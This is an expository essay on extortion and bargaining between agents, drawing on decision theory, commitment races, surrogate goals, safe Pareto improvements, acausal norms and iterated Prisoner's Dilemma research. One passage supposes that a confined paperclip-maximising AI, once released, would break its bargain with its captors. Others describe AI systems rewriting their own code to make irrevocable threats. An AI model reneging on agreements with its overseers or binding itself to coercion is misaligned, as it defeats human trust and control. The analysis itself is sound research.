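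Causal agents can avoid giving in to extortion by preparing for it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a possible victim may arrange to make giving in worse for itself. If Bob arranges in advance to lose an extra $9,500 whenever he pays an extorter, paying costs him $10,500 in total, and he will refuse even if he is a causal agent. DiGiovanni likewise argues that causal agents can commit in advance to resisting exploitation they expect, so the success of resolute agents is not by itself evidence for a rival decision theory.

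Functional decision theory also doesn't recommend refusing every sender. If Alice were a simple machine that pressed the button on everyone who didn't pay, and Bob expected to meet only such machines, he would pay. The advice changes if other senders could turn themselves into such machines. Suppose two of the 90 possible senders are stubborn by nature. Paying only stubborn senders costs Bob $2,000 if the other 88 don't change, but $90,000 if they all become stubborn in response. Refusing everyone costs him $20,000, so refusing is better if paying would make more than 18 of the others stubborn.

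In acausal extortion, the target receives no message, and a causal agent ignores the threat. Evidential and functional agents have not yet observed anything, so both can treat refusing as a reason to expect no threat. But an evidential agent that works out that Alice does punish refusals is in much the same position as if she had told it. The order in which agents work things out can therefore matter as much as the order in which they act.

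### Committing to the threat first

Alice can use the argument for refusal against Bob. If she commits to pressing the button on anyone who refuses, whatever she predicts they will do, Bob loses $1,000 if he gives in and $10,000 if he refuses. The table gives Alice's change from the default, followed by Bob's.

| | Bob refuses everyone | Bob pays only stubborn senders |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens regardless** | −500, −10,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |
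| **Alice threatens only if Bob would pay** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Being firm helps each side only if the other adapts to it. Alice doesn't threaten Bob if she learns before choosing that he refuses everyone, but he gives in if he learns before choosing that she threatens regardless of his policy. When neither knows the other's policy, refusing everyone never does better for Bob in this table than giving in to stubborn senders, and it may do much worse. Alice gains on average from threatening regardless if she thinks he is more than one-third likely to give in.

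DiGiovanni's main criticism of confident claims about refusal is that they assume the other side will adapt. A person who recommends a firm policy usually expects the other side to choose its best response, but refuses to adapt in turn for fear of exploitation. The other side may reason the same way. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob will pay, and commits to her threat on that basis. Given that belief, the threat has an expected value of $100 to her. If Bob in fact refuses everyone, both lose, even though Alice acted sensibly given what she knew.

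DiGiovanni doubts that sufficiently capable agents will all reach the same policy, because two agents that accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or expect to meet different opponents. There may also be no single best way to bargain, since how well a method works depends on who else is bargaining. He still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and that extreme demands will be less common than fair ones because fewer agents accept them, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

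### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both sides have reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

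It is unclear what "first" means for agents that never interact. Two universes may have no common clock, and neither agent sees when the other commits. Kokotajlo answers that clock time is only a metaphor. Each agent learns about the other while making its own choices, and adapts those choices to the commitments it has learned about so far. If Alice lives a billion years before Bob but works out his policy before settling her own, and Bob settles his without thinking about her, then Bob has committed first in the relevant sense.

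Agents have a reason to commit before they have thought much about one another. Bob can hold out against Alice more easily if he hasn't yet worked out that she will punish him. But he needs to think about distant agents to find trades, and an agent that commits in ignorance may commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because others are predicting the agent's thoughts and acting on them, so bluffing is impossible.

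Early commitments can lead to conflict even between well-meaning agents. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than your share under the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide and the first system can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. The first insists on 50 and the second on 67, a total of 117, so each sees the other as a bully and punishes it.

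Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, which may suggest that agents can manage this problem. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make irrevocable commitments by changing its own code, and may be harder to retaliate against than a person. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't carry out the threat, but an agent able to bind itself to anything could. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

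Updateless agents can act later on whatever policy they would have chosen earlier, so they may not need to rush to commit first. DiGiovanni grants that this may prevent commitments that are bad only because they were hasty. But two updateless agents may both decline to let their demands depend on what they learn about each other. They are then playing Chicken without seeing each other, and the more each expects the other to give way, the more reason it has to hold firm. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as a way of making many commitments at once.

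*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay, proposed a simple defence against acausal influence, which is to commit before simulating the other agent. Its author then reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and still claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

Agents in contact could also make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, during which each side can see the other's commitment and revise its own. This doesn't help distant agents, because they never see each other's provisional commitments.

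### The range of stable bargains

Even if Alice and Bob could read each other's policies in full, many outcomes would still be possible. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

His construction starts with any outcome that the players might want to reach. All players submit the same program, which does the following:

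1. It compares its own text with the text of the other programs.
2. If all the texts match, it plays its owner's part in the chosen outcome.
3. If one player's text differs, it joins the others in holding that player to the lowest payoff they can impose.

That lowest payoff, the player's floor, is the most it can still get when all the other players act to minimize its payoff. Tennenholtz proved that an outcome can be a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least its floor. Game theorists call both this result and the earlier one about repeated games folk theorems.

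Alice can make Bob lose all $10,000 by pressing the button. Bob can refuse to pay her but can't take anything from her, so at worst she ends up where she started. Any payment from nothing to almost $10,000 can therefore be an equilibrium. For a payment of $7,000, both submit the same program, under which Bob pays $7,000 and Alice doesn't press the button if the two submitted texts match. If the texts differ, Bob's program pays nothing and Alice's presses the button. Neither gains by switching to another program. The same program with a payment of zero is equally stable, and Bob then keeps everything.

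In the pure trade, Alice's gift costs her 100 and is worth 300 to Bob. Either can decline and leave the other no better or worse off, so any price from 100 to 300 can be an equilibrium. Every deal in this range is a good offer, except that at 300 Bob only breaks even.

If Alice has both the button and the gift, she and Bob can trade at any price from $100 to his whole $10,000. Only a price below $300 leaves him better off than the default, and such prices make up about 2% of the range. The theorem gives no way to tell which equilibrium the agents will reach, so this 2% is not a probability. But the theorem does show that mutual prediction isn't enough to ensure the good outcome. The ROSE value and other bargaining solutions would narrow the range, but only if both sides accepted the same one.

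Tennenholtz's programs also have to match exactly. Kovarik and colleagues note that this takes exceptionally careful coordination. That would be hard for agents that never communicate. Proof-based programs avoid this problem but don't settle what each agent gives up.

Agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium. According to a 2026 post summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, researchers should stop assuming that bargaining agents play an equilibrium and should study what they could reasonably believe about each other. If Alice expects Bob to pay $7,000 and Bob expects to pay nothing, each may have a sensible policy given those beliefs, but Alice still presses the button.

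An agent with a more sophisticated decision theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, so the theory gives no reason to expect the generosity toward weaker agents that people sometimes hope for. Suppose people have confined an AI that wants only paperclips and would release it in return for half the universe. If they release it without being able to tell whether it will keep the deal, it does better by keeping everything, just as Alice did better to break her promise when Bob couldn't judge her well enough.

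### Surrogate goals

Neither refusal nor commitment is sure to prevent failed threats, so some researchers have looked for ways to make them less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed one such method in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account of it in 2017 and called it a surrogate goal.

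The idea is to give an agent, or its successor, an extra goal for senders to threaten instead of anything it originally valued. For Bob, it could work as follows:

1. He changes himself so that he minds if Alice carves a certain symbol into a barren rock. Nothing he valued before depends on it.
2. He makes sure that he would pay to prevent the carving exactly as often as he would pay to save his money.
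3. Carving the symbol costs Alice $490, while pressing the button costs her $500.
4. She therefore threatens to carve the symbol, and her demand is still $1,000.
5. If he refuses, she carves it, and he keeps his $10,000.

The table measures Bob's loss by his original values.

| Chance that Bob pays | Alice's expected gain, button | Alice's expected gain, symbol | Bob's expected loss, button | Bob's expected loss, symbol |
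|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250 | $255 | $5,500 | $500 |
| 0.7 | $550 | $553 | $3,700 | $700 |
| 0.9 | $850 | $851 | $1,900 | $900 |

Alice does slightly better and Bob does much better. A surrogate goal reduces the harm that bad offers do, mainly when threats fail. It doesn't make bad offers rarer. It also doesn't turn them into good ones, because Bob still loses whatever he hands over.

The second step is the hardest because Bob may be tempted to refuse more often once only a symbol is at stake. If he would pay half the time to save his money, Alice goes back to threatening to use the button when his chance of paying to prevent the carving falls below about 49.7%. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests making the surrogate threat considerably cheaper for the sender, to offset the risk that the target is less likely to concede. If carving the symbol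 cost Alice $250, she would still prefer that threat to the button as long as Bob paid at least 40% of the time.

The drawback of this discount is that it can lead Alice to make threats she otherwise wouldn't. A threat that costs $250 to carry out is profitable if Bob pays more than 20% of the time, whereas without the discount he would have to pay more than a third of the time. If he pays 30% of the time, Alice threatens him only because of the surrogate goal, and he loses $300 on average.

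A surrogate goal can also make refusal safer. If Bob already refuses everyone, a stubborn sender that chooses the threat requiring the fewest resources will carve the symbol, and Bob will lose nothing he originally valued. A spiteful sender that wants him to lose his money would still press the button.

The symbol can be better for Bob than the button without being his best option. If Alice responds to predictions and Bob pays half the time, the symbol cuts his expected loss from $5,500 to $500, but refusing everyone would cut it to zero. Oesterheld has pointed out this kind of gap in the case for surrogate goals. Showing that agents would use them requires comparing them with other changes the agents could make, as well as with the default.

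Surrogate goals are also harder to use between distant agents, because Alice has to predict that Bob has this goal and be able to threaten it in her own region. If she reasons only about his general type, she won't know about a symbol he chose himself. For her to predict his surrogate goal, a whole class of receivers would have to choose the same one without communicating.

### Safe Pareto improvements

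Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into what they called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. A safe one does this whatever bargaining strategies the two sides started with, so they don't have to agree on a fair division first.

In their version, two owners each send a delegate to bargain. The owners don't know how the delegates will bargain and have no reliable probabilities for the possible results. They can still tell the delegates to play a new game in which a clash is less harmful. Assuming the delegates play the new game as they would have played the old one, every result is at least as good for both owners as the corresponding old result. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies how to compare games using assumptions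 of this kind, without first deciding which equilibrium the players will reach.

DiGiovanni's agenda describes another form, called renegotiation. Suppose two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. The first demands half the influence over them, while the second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Both could keep these demands but add a clause that if the demands clash and the other side has a similar clause, they will fight for control without the device. They could also keep their demands and agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

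### When both sides would agree

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would choose such an arrangement for itself. The paper's arrangement leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands.

With a fallback of this kind, Bob could burn $1,000 whenever he refuses, and Alice would leave the button alone. Bob loses as much as if he had paid, so the fallback gives him no extra reason to refuse. Alice gets nothing, just as if she had given up her threat. Compared with Alice carrying out the threat, this saves Bob $9,000 and Alice $500.

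But if the fallback means that failed threats cost Alice nothing, she has more reason to make them. Suppose Bob pays only 10% of the time. Without the fallback, Alice would lose an average of $350 by threatening him, so she wouldn't do it. With the fallback, she threatens him, and he loses $1,000 whether he pays or refuses. Bob should therefore agree to the fallback only if it doesn't change what she threatens or demands.

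DiGiovanni's agenda gives two versions of this requirement. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side wouldn't join and there would be no fallback. That agent meets the first requirement but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

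Two other problems could prevent agreement. The sides may insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem. And an agent that stays out of the arrangement may bargain harder against those it knows are willing to join. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents don't expect this, because others gain nothing by bargaining harder against an agent that offers the fallback only to those who don't. But the 2026 agenda concedes that agents may react to coarser information, such as whether the other side uses such arrangements at all. It also reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

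Distance makes it easier to meet the paper's assumption that agents commit independently, because agents without contact can't respond to each other's announcements. The assumption that each agent can verify how the other would have behaved under different commitments is much harder to meet. Alice would have to predict both what Bob demands and what he would have demanded if she had stayed out. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty if an agent delegates fully to a successor that has one, since others would then have to check only the successor's goal.

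*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rest on commitments others can verify afterwards. In one form, the players agree how each result of a separate "token" game will settle the real one, then play the token game. Such methods suit agents that will see whether the other side kept its word, as Alice and Bob could if they lived in the same town. Distant agents would have to predict both the result of the token game and whether the other side honoured it.

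DiGiovanni notes in the agenda that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands while it still has something at stake has reason to keep them moderate. If it first commits to aggressive demands and then protects itself with a surrogate goal, others have little reason to go along with the change. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might rule these out by committing too early.

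## How the presence of many agents changes the balance

So far, Alice has mostly dealt with Bob alone. If other agents are watching, how she treats him also affects how they treat her, and this effect is different for threats than for trades.

### Threats in front of an audience

Suppose Alice can extort twenty people like Bob, and he is the first to refuse. Punishing him would gain her nothing if he were her only target, but if the other nineteen are watching, it shows them that she carries out her threats. If this makes each of them three percentage points more likely to pay $1,000, she gains $570 on average, which is more than the $500 it costs her to punish Bob.

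She may even want someone to resist. She makes $18,500 if one person refuses and the rest then pay in full, but only $18,000 if nobody refuses and all twenty haggle her down to $900 each. Bob's refusal policy doesn't protect him here, because she punishes him to get the others to pay.

Brinksmanship, the threat to wreck a deal unless the other side offers more, makes a worse impression. Suppose Alice can sell each of the twenty something that costs her 100 and is worth 300 to them, so a price of 200 splits the gain equally. She demands 280 from Bob, he refuses, and she walks away to prove she is serious. She loses the 100 she would have gained from a fair sale, and the others now know that she wrecks fair deals. They will offer her fewer and worse deals, because customers, unlike the targets of a threat, can avoid her by going elsewhere.

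Some customers and suppliers can't go elsewhere either. If a small supplier depends on one huge retailer, the retailer can ruin it by not buying, so a threat not to buy works much like extortion. People may also disagree about what is fair, in which case Alice can bargain hard as long as most of her audience doesn't think she is going too far.

An audience can also hurt an extorter. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that making threats shows a willingness to be uncooperative, which may put off future trading partners. The essay argues, with considerable uncertainty, that this probably outweighs the gain in credibility in most cases. However, school bullies and mafia members may gain status by carrying out threats.

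The balance also depends on how many agents there are on each side:

- **One sender and one receiver.** The United States and the Soviet Union were in roughly this position during the Cold War. Neither could walk away, and there was no clear default, so extortion and brinksmanship were hard to tell apart. With no audience of comparable power, the outcome depended on how credible each side seemed to the other. Wrecking a fair deal could help only by making the same rival give way later.
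- **One sender and many receivers.** Extortion pays best here, because one punishment can frighten everyone else. Wrecking a fair deal drives the other partners away.
- **Many senders and one receiver.** A government that refuses to negotiate with hostage-takers is an example. If it pays one group, others will try. Even if refusing costs ten times as much as paying, one refusal costs less than eleven payments. The senders have no other receivers to impress, so they have little reason to carry out their threats. A sender that wrecks a fair deal simply loses the business to another sender.
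- **Many senders and many receivers.** Each sender wants a reputation for punishing, and each receiver wants a reputation for refusing. A sender may attack Bob or spare him for reasons that have nothing to do with him. Several patterns can be stable, as in the hawk–dove game from biology, where fighting pays if most others give way and giving way pays if most others fight. Wrecking fair deals still doesn't pay, because everyone has other partners.

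### What remains when nobody is watching

A distant receiver never sees Alice punish anyone, so she can't frighten it by punishing Bob. She no longer gains anything when Bob resists, and threats lose the advantage they had when others were watching. But receivers that can predict her policy can tell whether she would punish them without seeing her punish anyone.

Suppose Alice must choose a single policy for twenty distant receivers. If one of them would refuse, threatening them all still earns her $18,500. As before, she can't spare the one that refuses without dropping the threat against the others. Dropping the threat is better for her only if at least fourteen would refuse, because the threat would then bring in at most $6,000 and cost at least $7,000.

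This gives the receivers a coordination problem. If at least fourteen would refuse, Alice threatens nobody and all twenty keep their money. If fewer would, each one that refuses loses $10,000 and each one that pays loses $1,000. One receiver's refusal prevents the threats only if exactly thirteen others would refuse. A receiver that chooses independently should therefore refuse only if it thinks exactly thirteen others refusing is more than nine times as likely as fewer than thirteen refusing.

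Receivers that reason alike can resist a sender that would defeat them one at a time, because their choices are correlated. If all twenty are sure to make the same choice, refusing costs them nothing, while paying costs them $1,000 each.

Lack of contact matters less when one receiver, Bob, faces many senders. They can all predict his refusal policy, so he doesn't need a record of past refusals. But in a large universe, few receivers are likely to be the only one of their kind. A sender that reasons about broad types will treat Bob as one of many, so he faces the coordination problem again.

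Alice has no reputation to lose among distant trading partners, but a partner that predicts she will insist on 280 can focus instead on agents that ask for 200. She therefore doesn't benefit from refusing fair deals if partners can predict such details and have alternatives. If they know only her general type, they can't tell her apart from fairer agents of the same type.

### Trading with a whole population

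Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that trading with one distant partner at a time is inefficient. A civilisation does better to work out what distant civilisations as a whole would value and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. Suppose that ten of 1,000 civilisations want paperclips and 400 want less suffering. If making paperclips is worth 5 units to each of the ten, and the same effort spent reducing suffering is worth 1 unit to each of the 400, then the paperclips produce 50 units of value and the reduction in suffering produces 400.

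Critch calls these civilisations a society as well as an economy, because they can agree on norms. A norm against deals that harm third parties is as easy to write down as a trade. A civilisation can support such a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose an embargo.

An embargo could deter extortion. Suppose a threat against Bob is worth $850 to Alice on average, and she gains $100 from trading with each of twenty other agents. If at least nine of them would refuse to trade with anyone they predict will extort, she does better to leave Bob alone. But if she extorts anyway, each agent that joins the embargo loses its own gain from trading with her, so each would rather leave the embargo to the others. An embargo also wouldn't deter an agent that gains nothing from trade.

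These norms can seem circular, since each civilisation keeps them because it expects the others to. Critch's answer uses Payor's lemma, a result in logic related to Löb's theorem. Let *x* be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm, and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose the civilisations can prove this rule: if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*, then *x* is true. In other words, they will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of everyone keeping it would be enough. The lemma shows that they do keep it:

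1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* implies *x*" is also true, because every statement implies a true one.
2. So if there is a proof of *x*, there is also a proof that □*x* implies *x*.
3. By the rule, *x* is then true. This shows that □*x* implies *x*.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof that □*x* implies *x*.
5. By the rule again, *x* is true.

However, the lemma applies to any statement *x*, including "the weak pay tribute to the strong", so we can't infer from it which norms a society would adopt.

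Critch thinks moral philosophy has long worked on this question, in a rough way, by asking what beings that reflect on how to behave would agree on. He considers respect for boundaries a likely answer. Cell membranes, fences, firewalls and national borders are all boundaries in his sense, and respecting one means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation would need some form of consent before visiting another or filling the other's region with copies of itself.

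This norm might not rule out acausal extortion. Alice crosses a boundary when she destroys Bob's money, but a distant sender that creates suffering to pressure civilisation A acts only in its own region. The norm would forbid this only if it also protected the beings that suffer there.

Another of Critch's examples, which is more relevant to extortion, is that if someone opens their mind to another's influence, the other should give them true and helpful beliefs. A civilisation that models a distant sender lets that sender influence its decisions, and a threat arguably abuses this openness.

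### Who would keep the norms

Critch does not expect these norms to be self-enforcing. He points out that people often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms.

A reader's review published with *Acausal normalcy* agrees that thinking about the acausal economy as a whole is useful, but questions whether its norms would protect humans. Agents are usually nice to others so that others will be nice in return, but this matters less to agents with little to fear. As in an earlier example, an agent may do better if everyone practises extortion, provided it is confident enough that it would be sending threats rather than receiving them. Strong agents may follow the norms because they are unsure whether others are stronger. But this uncertainty may only partly offset their power, so the norms could still favour them.

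The norms may also exclude weaker parties. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* compares humanity to a child in a room of adults, some friendly and others not, who have norms and laws among themselves. Those norms help the child only if the adults apply them to children. According to the review, humans might not be advanced enough for the norms to cover them, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as defectors whom others may mistreat.

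The norms also might not resemble human morality. In the review's hypothetical example, most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we don't know, so there is a norm against them that has never occurred to us. That norm would do us little harm, but the same process could produce a norm in favour of something we hate.

Critch argues that most species that exist want to exist, so they are unlikely to agree on rules under which they shouldn't exist. He also expects a norm against making the other norms too hard to discover. The first argument gives reason to think the norms would let a species survive, but not that they would prevent others from exploiting it. The review also expresses doubt that proofs are the right model of acausal trade, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple programs like FairBot.

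### Resistance as a public good

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes work against extortion as a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, also known as a public goods game. Suppose any of 100 agents can spend 50 on a measure that reduces each agent's expected loss from threats by 2. The measure is worth 200 in total but only 2 to the agent that provides it, so nobody has a reason to provide it. If the measure would save one especially vulnerable agent 60, that agent should provide it even if nobody else does. Vulnerable agents will therefore tend to contribute the most.

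Agents in contact with each other could persuade others to refuse threats, or could form coalitions that punish extorters. Allies that oppose only the threatened harm, rather than extortion itself, won't help a target with unusual values. Distant agents can't recruit allies, so they can discourage extortion only through their own policies, such as refusing threats or refusing to trade with extorters.

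Free-riding can also hurt the sender. Suppose Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. She demands $100 from each and presses it unless all ten pay. If each person thinks the others are each 90% likely to pay, independently, there is a 39% chance that all nine others will. Paying $100 for a 39% chance of saving $1,000 is worthwhile. If the others are each only 70% likely to pay, that chance falls to 4%, and paying is no longer worthwhile. If Alice settles for nine payments, each person has a reason to hope the other nine will pay.

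A distant sender that threatens to create suffering puts pressure on many receivers at once, because they all care about the same harm. But each may leave it to someone else to give in.

### Threat auctions

A receiver may also face more demands than it can meet. Suppose civilisation A can afford ten payments of 1,000, and twenty distant senders each threaten a separate harm of 10,000. A can pay only half of them and would do best to pay those that threaten the most harm, so each sender has a reason to threaten more than its rivals. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a threat auction.

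More senders may then join in. If A chooses at random whom to pay and a sender loses 500 when its threat fails, threats remain profitable with fewer than thirty senders. With thirty, A pays ten of them and is harmed by the other twenty, losing 210,000 in total.

According to the essay, threat auctions may not work well, because a policy of never paying becomes more attractive as the number of senders grows. In this example, A loses less than 210,000 by refusing everyone if at most twenty of the thirty senders would threaten it regardless of its policy.

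Auctions are even less promising when all the threats are against the same thing. If ten people each threatened to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he gave them $1,000, he would gain nothing by paying, because satisfying them all would take the full $10,000. Threatened harms in separate regions add up instead, so a distant receiver could still have a reason to give in to some senders when it can't give in to them all.

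### Extortion in repeated games

Researchers have studied a form of extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same two players meet again and again. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. Suppose Alice and Bob play with Hofstadter's payoffs, and their average scores per round are *a* and *b*. Alice can ensure that

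*a* − 1 = χ(*b* − 1),

where 1 is the payoff when both defect and χ, the extortion factor, is at least 1. If χ is 3, Bob can't gain anything over mutual defection unless Alice gains three times as much.

She only has to remember the previous round to do this. For example, with a χ of 3, she can cooperate with probability 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only Bob did, and 0 if neither did. Bob then maximises his own score by always cooperating.

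| Extortion factor χ | Alice's score if Bob always cooperates | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

As χ rises, Bob's score approaches the 1 he would get if both defected, so he has less reason to cooperate. If χ is 3 and he always defects instead of always cooperating, he loses 0.91 points per round and Alice loses 2.73. His defection might persuade her to ask for less, but not if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it.

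Alice's strategy is extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, but it leaves Bob 0.91 better off than mutual defection would. If mutual defection is the default, her strategy is an unfair but good offer, like the unequal deals that joint simulation made possible. Research on these strategies is direct evidence about how agents divide gains but only indirect evidence about bad offers.

The same mathematics can support fair treatment. In Press and Dyson's online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press explains that each player can also set the other's score anywhere between 1 and 3. Two players who know this could agree to give each other 3 and to punish a violation by temporarily lowering the violator's score. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither controls its own score.

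### Extortion in populations

In the same discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that a successful strategy spreads, so extorters increasingly meet other extorters. If two players each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, both end up with a payoff of 1.

In a large population made up only of extorters with a χ of 3 and players who always cooperate, extortion spreads while it is rare, because extorters average about 3.73 and cooperators about 3. It stops spreading once extorters make up four-ninths of the population. Both groups then average about 2.5, so everyone is worse off than if nobody practised extortion.

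Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which players tend to copy those with higher scores. With their settings, extortion did well only in populations of no more than about ten players. In a population of two, an extorter only has to outscore its one opponent, but in a larger population, players who cooperate with each other can score more on average than an extorter that beats each of them individually. For example, one cooperative strategy, which repeats a move that worked well and otherwise changes it, outscores extorters in direct competition if there are more than χ + 1 players.

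Extorters could still help cooperation develop in these simulations. Against players who always defect, extorters score no worse than the defectors do, so they can replace the defectors by chance. Cooperative players can then replace the extorters.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that a group of generous strategies does much better. A generous player keeps cooperating after both have cooperated and punishes defection only mildly. If cooperation breaks down, it loses more than its opponent. When higher scores give only a slight advantage in spreading, such a strategy resists replacement in a population of *N* players if its loss is at most (2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) times its opponent's loss. This limit on generosity is 1.25 for three players, about 1.7 for ten and close to 2 for large populations.

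In simulations with 100 players, populations that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, evolution strongly favoured generous strategies in all but very small populations. These populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. In very small populations, extorters were common and generous players were almost absent.

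Extorters can avoid some of these limits. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze showing that strategies like Press and Dyson's are generally unstable but can be effective if players can recognise an opponent's type. An extorter could then cooperate with other extorters and exploit everyone else. Hilbe and colleagues also found that extortion can succeed between two separate populations, because extorters in one never have to play against each other. The population that adapts more slowly has the advantage, just as a stubborn agent does in a commitment race when the other side adapts. In one simulation, the slower population took more than 90% of the gains.

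A larger group can also make extortion harder within a single game. According to *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, as the number of players contributing to a shared project grows, it becomes harder for one player to enforce a fixed ratio between its own gain and the others'.

### Experiments with people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested how people respond to these strategies. Sixty volunteers from a first-year biology course in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. They didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. In each round, a player earned €0.30 if both cooperated, €0.10 if both defected, €0.50 for defecting alone and nothing for cooperating alone.

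| Program | Number of people | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extorting programs earned more than their human opponents, and the generous programs earned less than theirs. Yet the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorting ones, because people cooperated with them 67.7% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the extorting programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing against extorting programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those playing against generous ones.

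Both kinds of program gave people similar financial reasons to cooperate, so people who refused to cooperate with an extorter were punishing it at their own expense. Against the strong extorter, cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a person about 1.1 cents per round and the program about 2.9 cents. Over half the participants said that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions. Many people thus seem willing to refuse unfair terms even when they lose money by refusing, as a refusal policy requires. But the programs could not change their strategies, so these refusals could not win better terms.

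Other experiments suggest that extortion succeeds when the extorter has more power or a separate reason to win:

- In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, who could be replaced. Those who used it to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.
- *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extorters earned less than generous players until they received a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners.
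- D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

### Applying the results to distant agents

Players in repeated games see each other's moves and respond in the next round. Distant agents have no next round, so they can't reward cooperation, gradually discipline an extorter or enforce Press's treaty. Joint simulation would work like a repeated game, but only if both agents could watch the same simulation.

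The results on populations also assume that successful strategies spread. Distant civilisations can't copy each other's successful policies because they never find out how well those policies worked, and an unsuccessful civilisation doesn't lose its region to a more successful one. Extorters' advantage in very small populations doesn't carry over either, because it comes from outscoring a competitor, and a distant sender gains nothing from that unless it is spiteful.

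The evidence may be more relevant to which kinds of agents arise. The members of a civilisation do meet repeatedly, so if there are many of them, they may develop generous habits towards one another, but they may not treat outsiders the same way. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment in which people elected representatives to deal with other groups. They favoured representatives who contributed less and got the other groups to make up the difference.
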